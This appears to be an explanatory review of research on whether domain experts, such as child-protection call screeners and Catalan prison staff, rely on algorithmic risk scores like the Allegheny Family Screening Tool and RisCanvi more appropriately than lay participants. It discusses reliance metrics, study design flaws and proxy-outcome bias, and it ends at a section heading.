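# Does domain expertise change how people rely on AI predictions? Evidence from social workers and lay participants

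## What counts as relying well, and who counts as an expert?

A call screener at a child protection hotline takes reports of possible abuse or neglect and recommends whether the agency should investigate. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, she also sees a risk score, which is a statistical model's estimate of how likely an outcome is. Suppose a teacher calls about a boy who has come to school hungry all week. County records show earlier reports about the family and a father who has been in jail, and the score is high. The teacher also mentions that the mother lost her job this month and that a grandmother has moved in to help, which no database records. The screener can follow the score or disregard it. Does her training help her know when to disregard it?

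Doctors, lenders and judges may all have to decide whether to follow a model's prediction. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveys over 100 papers on decisions that people make with such predictions. A person can err by following a wrong prediction or by rejecting a right one. Experiments and field data can test whether professional knowledge makes either error rarer, but the answer depends on how researchers count the errors and whom they count as an expert.

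### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) in August 2016. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, July 2026) calls it the first automated predictive risk model to support decisions in child protection, and covers the model's third version. An undated page on the county's website, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, presents the tool as still in use. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the AFST under contract to the county, so they know firsthand how it works and also have a stake in its reputation.

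State staff first sort each report, or referral, into one of two legal classes. Reports of abuse as Pennsylvania law defines it are Child Protective Services referrals, which the county must investigate. The rest, mostly reports of neglect, are General Protective Services referrals. The county may decline to investigate these, and the score bears on the decision only for them. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) reports that they made up about 82% of referrals after the county introduced the tool.

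The screener talks to the caller, looks up the people on the referral and runs the tool. The model uses county records on the alleged victims, other children in the home, parents, other household members and alleged perpetrators. Those records cover past child welfare reports, the courts, jail and other county systems, and the child's birth record. Race is not an input. Rittenhouse and colleagues point out that the screener has access to all of this information herself but may lack the time to read it closely and may not know how to weigh it.

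For each child in the home, the model estimates the probability that a court will order the child's removal within two years if the county investigates. The tool turns this estimate into a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest score among the children. In the second version, each step covers five percent of child-referrals (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*), so a 20 puts a child in the top five percent by estimated risk. The score is therefore a rank, so a 20 does not mean that removal is certain, and a 10 does not mean a 50% chance. The model predicts removal, a recorded event, as a proxy for the harm that screeners worry about, although the county's web page describes the score as an estimate of harm.

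Near the ends of the scale, the screener may see a recommendation instead of a number. Under the rules in place in April 2024, a score of 18 to 20 in a household with at least one child under 16 brings up a "high-risk protocol" notice and sets the default to investigation. A score of 1 to 12 in a household where every child is 7 or older brings up a "low-risk protocol" notice and sets the default to no investigation (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). The screener then makes her recommendation, and a supervisor makes the final decision. Supervisors regularly override the defaults. If the county investigates, a different worker visits the family and never sees the score. The intake office makes more than 80 screening decisions a day.

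### When is a score wrong?

To mark a prediction right or wrong, researchers compare it with ground truth, the recorded outcome. An experimenter can pick old cases whose outcomes are on file. For a live report in Allegheny County, the outcome may take two years to appear, and for many reports it never does. Vaithianathan and colleagues had 82,211 child-referral records and built the second version from the 45,801 in which the county had investigated. For the other children, nobody can observe whether an investigation would have ended in removal. Some decisions have no ground truth. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, a 2026 paper on how people choose among AI advisors, notes that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer, and without one, researchers cannot say that someone followed advice too much.

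Developers usually summarise the quality of a risk score with the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. For example, suppose two children who later enter foster care had scores of 18 and 9, and two who stay at home had scores of 12 and 5. There are four ways to pair a child who entered care with one who stayed at home. The child who entered care has the higher score in three of those pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

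The second version of the AFST had an AUC of 0.76 (0.74 for Black children and 0.77 for other children), which means it ranked the wrong child higher in roughly one pair in four. The developers had reported 0.77 to 0.78 for the first version, but later judged those figures too high because siblings could be split between the data used to build the model and the data used to test it.

An AUC describes a whole ranking and does not identify any one score as a mistake. If a child with a score of 14 stays safely at home, the score was not wrong in any simple sense, since many children at raised risk never enter care. Counting wrong predictions requires yes-or-no predictions, so a risk score needs a cut-off, such as the one the county sets for its high-risk protocol. When a study uses graded scores, its "errors" depend partly on the cut-off the researchers chose.

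### Following, rejecting and the price of each

Reliance is the extent to which a person's final decision follows an AI prediction. It differs from trust, which is an attitude. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental papers, gives the example of someone who has to rely on a system despite not trusting it highly. What people say about their reliance can also differ from what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation. If a social worker says in an interview that she ignores the tool's score, this is evidence about her view of the tool but only weak evidence about her decisions.

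Over-reliance means following a prediction that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is right. As rates:

- over-reliance rate = wrong predictions followed ÷ all wrong predictions
- under-reliance rate = right predictions rejected ÷ all right predictions

Calibrated reliance, which many papers call "appropriate reliance", means following predictions when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong.

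The two rates have to be read together, as a small example shows. An AI gives yes-or-no predictions on 100 cases and is right on 80. Two workers decide all 100 with its help.

| | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions followed, of 20 | 12 | 6 |
| Over-reliance rate | 60% | 30% |
| Right predictions rejected, of 80 | 8 | 22 |
| Under-reliance rate | 10% | 27.5% |
| Cases decided correctly | 80 | 72 |

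Worker A catches 8 of the AI's errors and accepts 72 of its right answers, making 80 correct decisions. Worker B catches 14 errors but accepts only 58 right answers, making 72 correct decisions. B's over-reliance rate is half of A's, but B is less accurate. A study that reported only how often people followed wrong predictions would rank B first, so a lower over-reliance rate does not by itself show better reliance.

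For yes-or-no decisions the arithmetic is general. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, and a person has over-reliance rate *o* and under-reliance rate *u*, then

accuracy = *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*).

When *p* is 0.8, right predictions outnumber wrong ones four to one, so one percentage point of under-reliance lowers decision accuracy as much as four points of over-reliance.

B is better than A at telling wrong predictions from right ones. B rejects 70% of wrong predictions and 27.5% of right ones, a gap of 42.5 points, while A rejects 40% and 10%, a gap of 30. But B rejects so many right predictions that B's accuracy suffers when the AI is fairly good. If the AI were right only half the time and both workers kept the same rejection rates, A would get 65 cases in 100 right and B about 71. They would be equally accurate if the AI were right in about 63% of cases. Changing the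 quality of the AI can therefore reverse a ranking of experts and novices by accuracy, even if nobody's behaviour changes.

Accuracy is also an incomplete measure of reliance. Someone who copied every prediction would have an over-reliance rate of 100% and still score 80, the same as Worker A. Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. Failing to investigate when a child is in danger and investigating a family without cause are different harms, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services lists reducing each as a separate aim of the AFST.

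Research results have the same problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised participants' overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and by 3.8 with another. Yet participants overrode incorrect advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and there was no detectable difference between the explanations' effect on following correct advice and their effect on following incorrect advice. The overall score therefore rose without evidence that people had become better at telling good advice from bad.

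Many researchers still report only over-reliance or only under-reliance. Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance and 8 measured under-reliance. Another 8 used the agreement fraction, the share of decisions that match the AI's advice, which shows how much people rely on a tool but not whether they should.

### Before the advice and after it

Researchers usually run these experiments in one of two ways. In one, the participant judges a case alone, sees the AI's advice, and may then revise the answer. Psychologists developed this sequence, called the judge-advisor framework, to study advice between people. In the other, the participant sees the advice from the start and decides once. Among the papers in Raees and Papangelis, 20 used the two-step sequence, 4 showed the advice from the start, and some did both.

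A person's first answer, given before they see the AI's, matters because the two can agree by coincidence. Worker A ended up with the AI's wrong answer in 12 cases. If A would have given the same wrong answer unaided in 9 of them, the advice misled A in only 3. Without a record of A's first answers, a researcher cannot tell those 3 cases from the other 9, and all 12 count as over-reliance.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that deal with this problem. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas, which in words are:

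- relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person was wrong, the AI was right and the person switched to the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right
- relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Suppose A had been right from the start in the 8 cases where A rejected a wrong prediction. A was then right at first in 11 of the 20 cases that the AI got wrong, and kept the right answer in 8 of them. That gives A an RSR of 73%, even though A's over-reliance rate is 60%. The figures differ because the over-reliance rate counts every wrong answer A shared with the AI, while RSR considers only the cases where A was right at first.

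The table sets out all eight possible sequences and how each way of counting treats them.

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | By over- and under-reliance | By RAIR and RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | left out |
| wrong | wrong | right | calibrated | left out |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | lowers RAIR |
| wrong | right | right | calibrated | raises RAIR |
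| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | lowers RSR |
| right | wrong | right | calibrated | raises RSR |
| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | left out |
| right | right | right | calibrated | left out |

When the answer is a number, such as an estimated chance of rearrest, researchers can measure how far people move toward the AI's prediction. The weight of advice is the change from the first answer to the final one, divided by the distance between the first answer and the advice. Someone who starts at 30%, sees a prediction of 60% and settles on 45% has a weight of advice of 0.5. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) classes this measure and the share of answers that people switch as descriptive, meaning that they show how much people rely on the AI but not whether they rely on it appropriately.

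People's first answers, given before they see the AI's prediction, can also help measure how well they rely on it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people's results with the best that anyone could achieve by combining those people's own predictions with the AI's, and with the results of using either alone. If a group's own predictions contain nothing useful that the AI's lack, even perfect judgement about when to follow the AI will gain little. This matters when comparing experts with novices, because experts may give better first answers but still combine them badly with the AI's advice.

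The two-step sequence makes a study less realistic. People who must commit to an answer first have thought about the case before any advice arrives, and they may defend that answer afterwards. Work with a prediction often has no such step. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing screeners and supervisors in Allegheny County. They describe a process in which the screener gathers information, runs the AFST and then makes a recommendation, without recording a separate decision before seeing the score. RAIR and RSR can't be calculated without that initial decision, so researchers who use the county's records have to infer the score's effect in other ways.

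### Four things called expertise

"Expert" is as ambiguous as "reliance". Researchers in this literature use it for at least four different attributes, and a person can have any one of them without the others.

Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject of a decision, gained from training or work. A screener with domain expertise may know which details in a neglect report tend to signal danger and which point to poverty. Such knowledge makes critical use possible, in which a person judges a prediction against relevant information that the model lacks. A job title is only a rough guide to expertise. Kawakami and colleagues observe that social workers in American child welfare agencies typically entered the profession to work directly with children and families, and that their training has not necessarily prepared them for investigation. Long experience may also teach less than one would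 expect, because screeners can make thousands of recommendations and almost never find out which were mistakes. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, screeners in Allegheny County do not learn what became of the families they screened in or out, except in very rare cases such as a child's death.

Domain expertise also depends on the task. Lai and colleagues list experiments on bail decisions and cancer images, which professionals handle in practice, and experiments in which participants recommended medicines to imaginary aliens, a task that has no professionals. Made-up tasks let researchers control what participants know, but they also remove professional knowledge from the study.

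Experience with a tool comes from using it, so a veteran social worker has none on her first day with the AFST, while a participant in an online experiment has some after twenty practice cases. Even people who have used a tool for years may not understand it. The AFST had been in use for about five years when Kawakami and colleagues visited, but the screeners they interviewed did not know which data went into the score or how the model weighted them. Allegheny County Department of Human Services acknowledges this in its summary of the research. Some screeners had rerun the tool with slightly altered data to work out what changed the score.

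Statistical knowledge lets someone read a score correctly. It includes knowing that a 20 on the AFST is a rank, that an AUC of 0.76 leaves many pairs in the wrong order, and that a child can rank near the top for a rare outcome and still be unlikely to experience it. Removal is one such outcome. Among the discretionary referrals that Rittenhouse and colleagues studied, 5.4% ended in a removal within three months. A data analyst with no social work training may grasp these points at once when a skilled social worker does not.

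The fourth attribute is belief in one's own expertise, which Kawakami and colleagues treat separately from knowledge. They found that workers' reliance on the AFST depended both on what they knew about a case beyond the model's data and on how they rated the tool's abilities relative to their own. This confidence may or may not be accurate, and people without any training can have a lot of it. It can also easily affect measures of expertise, because studies mostly assess users' expertise by asking them about it, as Raees and Papangelis report.

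Group comparisons tend to combine these attributes. Researchers recruit and pay lay crowd participants through online platforms, without requiring training in the subject. Social workers differ from them in knowledge of families, and quite possibly in statistical training and self-confidence. The two error rates can help separate these explanations. If knowledge of the subject explains the difference, social workers should reject more of the wrong predictions without rejecting more of the right ones. If they are merely more confident, they should reject more of both, and they will make worse decisions when the tool is reasonably accurate.

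## Do lay participants and professionals use the same risk tool differently?

Researchers can test what professional knowledge adds by giving professionals and lay people the same cases and predictions. Manuel Portela, Carlos Castillo, Songül Tolan, Marzieh Karimi-Haghighi and Antonio Andres Pueyo did this between December 2020 and July 2021, with a version of a tool that prisons in Catalonia, Spain, use to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account. An earlier version with the same title (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) covers fewer participants.

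The tool is called RisCanvi, Catalan for "risk change". Prison staff interview each inmate about every six months and fill in up to 43 items on the inmate's record, family, health and attitudes. A formula turns the items into risk ratings for violent reoffending and several other outcomes, and staff then make their own assessment. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports 750 daily users, including psychologists, criminologists and social workers. Andres Pueyo was one of RisCanvi's main creators, so the research team had inside knowledge of the tool and a stake in it.

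### The cases and the prediction

For the experiment, the team replaced RisCanvi's formula, whose weights experts had chosen by hand, with a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that learns its weights from past cases. They fitted the model to the records of 597 inmates. Its AUC was 0.76, compared with 0.72 for the original formula.

Every participant judged the same 11 cases in random order. To protect privacy, the researchers created each case by combining features of similar inmates. Three cases counted as people who had gone back to prison and eight as people who had not. The researchers deliberately varied how hard the cases were for people and for the model. Error rates on these 11 cases therefore would not carry over to an ordinary caseload.

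Participants saw 23 risk factors, such as a history of violence or a lack of plans for the future, and estimated the risk of a new offence within two years. A second screen showed the model's prediction next to their own and let them change their answer. Control groups never saw the prediction. Before starting, everyone practised on three other cases and learned how each had turned out.

Three reoffenders and eight others make only 24 pairs, so a participant who reverses one pair changes their AUC by about 0.04. With so few cases, the choice of cases also has a large effect. In the first round, the model had an AUC of 0.61 on the chosen set, and swapping two cases raised it to 0.75.

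Most participants were asked to estimate the chance of an arrest for any new crime, while the model predicted return to prison for a violent one. Later groups saw a corrected question, which barely changed the results for lay participants.

### Who took part

The researchers recruited residents of Catalonia through Prolific as lay participants and paid them £7.50 an hour, plus a £1 bonus for an AUC above 0.7. The first round had 247 people, the second had 146, and a third, which used the corrected question, had 148. Most had been to university.

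These totals leave out people who didn't finish, skipped cases, or took less than five minutes or more than an hour. The researchers excluded 74 people in round one and 137 in round two, or 48% of those who started round two. They do not report how many people each rule excluded. The people who remained were probably more careful than those excluded, and if so, the round two results make lay participants look better than the full group that signed up would have.

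The researchers also recruited a "targeted" group of 29 domain experts (25 professionals and four master's students in criminology) and 25 data scientists (14 students and 11 professionals). They included the data scientists because they know statistics but have no expertise in prisons. Later the team added 14 more professionals, who answered the corrected question. Catalonia's Justice Department invited its staff to take part.

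The domain experts had backgrounds in psychology, criminology and social work, but Portela and colleagues do not report how many were social workers. The results therefore concern prison professionals in general and can't show whether social workers behave differently from psychologists.

Many of these experts were also young, with 16 of the 29 aged 18 to 25 according to the table of participants. Even if that includes all four students, at least 12 of the 25 professionals were under 26 and can't have had long careers. The 14 who joined later were older, nearly half of them 45 or over, and reported much more experience with risk tools. The percentages given for this group fit 17 people, not 14, which suggests that three others took part and are missing from the results.

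### Accuracy before and after the advice

The table gives average AUCs for participants who saw the model's prediction. It excludes round one, which had a weaker set of cases. Some participants used a percentage scale, a probability from 0% to 100%, while others used a relative scale, a score from 0 to 10 that compares the inmate with other inmates.

| Group | People | Percentage scale: before → after | Relative scale: before → after |
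|---|---|---|---|
| Lay participants, round 2 | 129 | 0.58 → 0.67 | 0.61 → 0.62 |
| Lay participants, round 3 | 131 | 0.59 → 0.67 | 0.64 → 0.66 |
| Data science students | 14 | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.59 → 0.67 |
| Data science professionals | 11 | 0.74 → 0.73 | 0.67 → 0.72 |
| Criminology students | 4 | 0.77 → 0.83 | 0.75 → 0.73 |
| Prison professionals, main group | 25 | 0.64 → 0.77 | 0.64 → 0.67 |
| Prison professionals, later group | 14 | 0.55 → 0.70 | 0.56 → 0.59 |

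In round one, lay participants who saw the prediction only as a category, such as "high", went from 0.60 to 0.62. Those who also saw a number went from 0.58 to 0.61.

Portela and colleagues conclude that the targeted participants outperformed the lay participants, and that this contradicts the idea that the two groups are interchangeable in tests of risk tools. On the percentage scale, the targeted participants gave better first answers (p = 0.006) and better final answers (p ≈ 0.01) than the lay participants in round two. The targeted participants' answers also improved after they saw the prediction (p = 0.019). A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were really no difference.

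Other results are weaker, because Portela and colleagues also report differences with p-values of up to 0.1, twice the usual limit of 0.05. One example is the targeted group's lead in final answers on the relative scale (p = 0.098). They also don't describe any correction for the number of comparisons. The 2022 version has 14 sets of predictions, which make 91 possible pairs, and 25 of these pairs had a p-value below 0.1. Chance alone would produce about nine. Most of the 25 differences are therefore probably real, but those with p-values close to 0.1 are weak evidence.

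A bigger problem is that the tests favouring the targeted group pool domain experts with data scientists, so they compare lay participants with people who have some relevant training. There is no separate test for the 29 domain experts.

Weighted by group size, the first answers of all 39 prison professionals had an average AUC of 0.61, compared with 0.60 for the 260 lay participants in rounds two and three who went on to see the prediction. Before getting any advice, the professionals therefore ranked these cases no better than people from Prolific, and the targeted group's early lead came largely from the data scientists and the four criminology students. Portela and colleagues attribute the later professionals' low scores to noise from a small sample, which is possible. They add that all targeted participants together average 0.64, but that figure includes the students and data scientists.

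After the advice, the professionals moved ahead of the lay participants on the percentage scale. Their two groups scored 0.77 and 0.70, against 0.67 in both rounds of lay participants. On the relative scale, one group of professionals scored slightly above the lay participants and the other scored below them. Copying the model every time would have scored about 0.75. On the percentage scale, the main group of professionals beat that by roughly half a pair out of 24, and the criminology students also beat it. No other group did on either scale.

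It is hard to tell how much of the professionals' gain came from the advice, because the study had no control group of professionals who never saw a prediction. Portela and colleagues instead used the 17 lay participants in round two's control group as a baseline. These participants had an AUC of 0.65 without ever seeing a prediction. Others started at 0.58 and reached 0.67 with one, only slightly better than the control group. Portela and colleagues suggest that people who expect advice put less effort into their first answer. If so, the improvement from first to final answer overstates the tool's benefit, and the professionals' first answers may understate how well they can do alone.

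### Who changed their answers

Portela and colleagues mention earlier research suggesting that experienced decision-makers may be more inclined to go against an algorithm. In their own experiment, domain experts revised their answers most often, in 37% of cases, compared with about 26% for lay participants and 13% for data scientists. Portela and colleagues give no significance test for these differences. The figures are the same in the 2022 and 2024 versions of the paper, so they probably exclude the 14 professionals who joined later.

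The revision rate measures how often people changed their estimates, but not whether they were right to do so or how large the changes were. A change from 40% to 41% counts as much as one from 40% to 80%.

How much people revise their answers also depends on how far they start from the model's prediction, since someone who already matches it has nothing to revise. Over the 11 cases, participants' first answers drifted toward the model's predictions, possibly because they were learning to anticipate them. It is unclear whether the professionals started further from the model than the lay participants did. In the 2022 version of the study, the authors wrote that the two groups started about equally far away, but in the 2024 version they wrote that the professionals started further away. If the 2024 version is right, some of the professionals' extra revisions may reflect larger initial disagreement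 rather than greater willingness to follow the model.

The 2024 appendix has two pieces of evidence on whether people followed right predictions more than wrong ones. The first is a count of the model's right and wrong predictions after its scores are converted to yes or no. This count can't be right, so it can't show how often following the model would have been a mistake. It has the model identifying one person who returned to prison and missing two, and clearing three who did not return and wrongly flagging six. Those figures would make the model wrong in two cases out of three, but they add up to 12 cases, and participants judged 11. They also conflict with the model's AUC of 0.75. With two of the three returners below the cut-off and most of the other people above it, the model could have correctly ranked at most 14 of the 24 pairs of a returner and a non-returner, which is an AUC of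 0.58.

The second piece of evidence is a plot of how far participants moved their estimates in each case, with the cases sorted by whether the model's estimate was too low, about right or too high. Portela and colleagues saw no sign that the model's accuracy affected how much people improved, and a case's place in the sequence mattered more. But the plot combines all participants, so it can't show whether professionals were better than lay participants at spotting bad predictions.

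This finding is consistent with the rise in AUC. Because the model ranked the cases better than most participants did, a person who moved halfway toward every prediction, good or bad, would usually end up with a better ranking without judging any of the predictions. The professionals' rise from 0.64 to 0.77 could therefore come from skill in choosing which predictions to follow, a general readiness to move toward them, or both.

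The appendix also reports how often each group flagged people who returned to prison and people who did not, but these figures don't help much. On the percentage scale, the main group of professionals supposedly flagged 18% of those who returned and 22% of those who did not after seeing the advice. That would be worse than guessing and is hard to reconcile with an AUC of 0.77. The researchers could answer the question properly, since they recorded a first answer, a prediction and a final answer for every case. With a cut-off, they could calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance for each group, but they report neither.

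### Confidence, risk factors and views on automation

Lay participants were slightly more confident than the trained groups. On a five-point scale, those in round two rated their confidence in their first answers at 3.9 on average, compared with 3.5 for domain experts and just under 3.6 for data scientists. The difference between lay participants and the targeted group was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Seeing the prediction hardly changed anyone's confidence.

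Lower confidence does not explain why the experts revised more, since the data scientists were about as unsure and revised least. Statistical skill does not account for the results either. On a three-question numeracy test, 59% of domain experts got at least two answers right, compared with 61% of lay participants in round two and 96% of data scientists. Portela and colleagues found no correlation between numeracy and accuracy, although three questions are a crude test of numeracy.

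Participants also picked the three risk factors that mattered most to them in each case. All groups favoured much the same 10 or 11 of the 23 factors. Domain experts leaned more toward factors that can change, such as a poor response to psychological treatment, while the other groups leaned more toward fixed ones, such as a history of violence. The top five factors for domain experts and lay participants differed only in that the experts' list included poor response to treatment and the lay participants' list included a violent current offence.

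On that one point, the model's weights matched the experts' view. Poor response to treatment raised its risk estimate, while a violent current offence lowered it after accounting for the other factors. But both groups also stressed a growing frequency and severity of crimes, which slightly lowered the estimate. The factor with the largest weight, having a significant role in crime, was in nobody's top five. The model's weights are uncertain, however, because it was based on only 597 past cases.

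Most participants chose a middle rating when asked how much of the job a computer should do, from 1 (nothing) to 5 (everything). Among domain experts, 48% wanted the system to suggest one risk level that they could change, and 38% wanted it to offer several options for them to choose from. Data scientists' answers varied more. Most groups wanted a little less automation at the end than at the start, but the 14 later professionals wanted more, with their rating rising from 3.0 to between 3.3 and 3.5. These answers are a poor guide to behaviour. In the discussions after the experiment, data scientists were more open to automation than domain experts, but they had been the least likely to change an answer after seeing the prediction.

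Those discussions involved 13 people in four small groups: three data scientists, four criminology students and six Justice Department staff, most of them psychologists. Many admitted rushing through the first few cases and slowing down when the model disagreed with them. The data scientists said they compromised between their own estimate and the model's. Domain experts sometimes did the same, but they kept their first answer when they felt confident about it. Nobody checked whether they were confident in the right cases, so this could reflect good judgement or stubbornness.

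The groups also interpreted the numbers differently. The domain experts considered a risk above 30% high and concerning, while some data scientists did not consider even 50% high. The experts thought of risk as something to reduce through treatment, for example from 37% to 20%. Some also believed they were working with the RisCanvi they use every day, although they had been told in the introduction that it was a different algorithm. Their revisions may partly reflect habits from using the real tool rather than knowledge of why people reoffend.

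### From the experiment to the prison

The experiment gave professionals little chance to use what they know. In prison, staff interview the inmate and can notice things the tool's items don't record. Here they had 23 answers on a screen, and the model used the same 23 plus age, gender and nationality. The professionals could apply general knowledge about reoffending, but they had no extra facts about the person, which left little room to use the predictions critically. In the discussions, the Justice Department staff complained that answers limited to yes, maybe and no did not capture an inmate's real situation, and that they could not question the inmate. The data scientists mostly accepted the cases as presented.

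The real RisCanvi tool makes errors that an experienced worker might catch. An audit by the Spanish firm Dribia found that it had failed to detect that inmates under 30 who committed violence in prison were likely to reoffend (Euronews, 2024). A psychologist who had seen many such inmates return to prison might raise the rating. We can't tell from eleven made-up cases whether professionals would do that.

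In daily use, staff seem to rarely disagree with RisCanvi's algorithm. Jordi Camps, an official at the Justice Department, told AlgorithmWatch that the algorithm's result matches the final rating in at least 95% of cases. About a hundred senior users, called validators, decide on that rating. The 95% figure can't be compared directly with the 37% revision rate, because it includes every case where staff would have reached the same rating on their own. Still, that agreement rate is very high for a tool with many false alarms. AlgorithmWatch cites a reanalysis of official figures from 2014 in which more than four in five of RisCanvi's predictions of reoffending were wrong.

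Martínez Cristóbal, a researcher at Universidad Rey Juan Carlos, argues that tools such as RisCanvi have led professionals to disregard their own judgement, which would make the high agreement a sign of over-reliance. Portela and colleagues' discussions with staff suggest another explanation. Staff said they sometimes "compensate" while filling in the items, marking one lower to make up for another that is high, until the score matches what they think is right for that person. The records then show perfect agreement, even though the worker decided first and adjusted the inputs to fit.

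Castillo Ocaranza, the study's second author, later described the tool as about as accurate as human experts and generally more lenient than prison officials. If officials would be harsher on their own but agree with the tool 95% of the time, either they lower their own ratings or they raise the tool's scores by changing the items. A log of every change to the items, with the score before and after, would help distinguish between these explanations.

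## Can practice teach novices to disagree with a score as experienced workers do?

Unlike the professionals in the Catalan experiment, call screeners often have information about a case that the model lacks. *Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised online experiment on child maltreatment screening in which participants had case narratives that the AI model did not. Novices got quick, low-stakes practice at making these decisions with the AI's help. This practice led them to disagree with the AI in patterns that resembled those of experienced workers.

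If novices can learn through practice to disagree with a score as experienced workers do, they do not need years of social work to do it. But the finding is about how closely novices resemble experienced workers, not how accurate their decisions are. The researchers deliberately did not just mark each decision right or wrong.

### Critical use

Most research on teaching people to use AI advice relies on tasks with known answers. In a training system that MIT News described in 2023, a trainee might see a blurry photo of a highway at night and an AI's prediction of whether it shows traffic lights. She can answer yes or no herself, or use the AI's answer. If she is wrong, the system shows her the correct answer and how well people and the AI do on similar images. At the end, it repeats the exercises she got wrong. She might learn to ignore the AI's predictions for photos of highways at night.

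This works because the photo either shows traffic lights or does not, and the trainee and the AI are answering the same question. Kawakami and colleagues point out that tools in social work, criminal justice and health care often don't meet this condition. A recorded outcome can be used to mark a decision fairly only if it matches both what the AI predicts and what the person is trying to achieve. Removal from home matches what the AI predicts but not the screener's aim, which is to keep a child safe.

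The researchers therefore define good reliance, which they call critical use, by how a person reaches a decision. A screener uses a low score critically if she overrides it because the caller described a fresh injury, but not if she overrides it because she dislikes computers, even if the child later turns out to be in danger. She can also use the score critically and agree with it, if she considers what the caller said and finds nothing that outweighs the score.

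Critical use describes how someone makes a decision, so researchers still need other evidence that deciding this way helps children. Someone can weigh extra information conscientiously and still judge it badly, for instance by giving too much importance to a vivid but misleading story.

### When a sound override counts as an error

Suppose a neighbour calls a hotline one evening about a six-year-old boy. His stepfather is drunk and threatening to hurt him, and his mother is at work until morning. The county has few records on the family, so the model estimates a low chance of removal from home and gives a score of 3 out of 20. The screener recommends an investigation anyway. A caseworker visits that night, the mother comes home, and the stepfather moves out for good. Two years later, the boy is still living safely with his mother.

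A researcher who uses court-ordered removal as the outcome will count the score of 3 as a correct prediction, because no court removed the boy. The screener's override will then count as under-reliance, even though the boy was in danger and the override protected him.

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a causal diagram, whose arrows show what influences what, to explain how such mistakes arise. It separates the outcome that people care about, *Y\** (here, harm to the child), from the proxy outcome in the records, *Y* (removal). The model uses recorded data, *X*, while people can also use information that the model lacks, *Z*, such as the neighbour's account. The decision, *D*, can change both outcomes. Scoring *D* against *Y* makes sense only if removal is a good proxy for harm and the decision does not change what happens next, and neither was true in the boy's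 case.

Guerdan and colleagues list five sources of bias in proxy outcomes. All five can occur at a child protection hotline.

| Source of bias | How it can arise at a hotline |
|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | Removal differs systematically from harm, since some harmed children stay at home. |
| Intervention effects | An investigation can bring help that prevents a removal, so the records do not show what would have happened without it. |
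| Selective labels | Removals after screening appear only for children whose families the county investigated. |
| Selection bias | If past screeners investigated some groups more than others, the model has more outcomes to learn from for those groups and may work less well for the rest. |
| Confounding | A caller's account affects the decision and also points to later harm. If no database holds it, statistical corrections cannot fully remove its influence. |

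A more accurate model would not solve the problem. Guerdan and colleagues recommend the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment from Chouldechova and colleagues in which people imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and consider which concerns remain. A perfect predictor of removal would still have given the boy a low score, because he was never going to enter care.

Social workers have had this difficulty with such scores. In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) watched teams of social workers review cases in a simulation. The workers had the ages of everyone involved, a written description of the possible abuse and a risk score like the AFST's. They discussed each case for five to ten minutes before deciding. All three teams had reservations about using the model, partly because they were unsure what a forecast of removal implied for their decision.

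*Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2022), a workshop paper that preceded the experiment, describes a similar mismatch in Allegheny County. Screeners there focused on a child's short-term safety, while the model predicted indirect signs of risk over a much longer period. The tool's designers meant its long-term predictions to complement the screeners' short-term focus, but nobody had made clear to the screeners how to combine the two.

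The proxy problem makes some good overrides look like errors, but that doesn't mean every override is sound. A screener who overrides a high score because a child seems safe tonight may be ignoring trouble that has built up over years, which the designers intended the score to bring to her attention.

Few experiments can distinguish the two. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on decisions with AI predictions and found that 66 of them assumed that the proxy is the outcome people care about, that the person has no information the model lacks, and that the decision does not affect the outcome. These assumptions do not hold at a hotline, but they are harmless in some tasks. In one of the 66 experiments, for example, people estimated the number of jellybeans in a picture, and their estimates could not change how many there were.

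Two of the other six experiments examined what happens when people have information the model lacks, and both used house prices. According to Guerdan and colleagues, as of 2023 no experiment had a way to distinguish justified scepticism about a model that predicts the wrong target from aversion to algorithms.

### Practice, feedback and the caller's story

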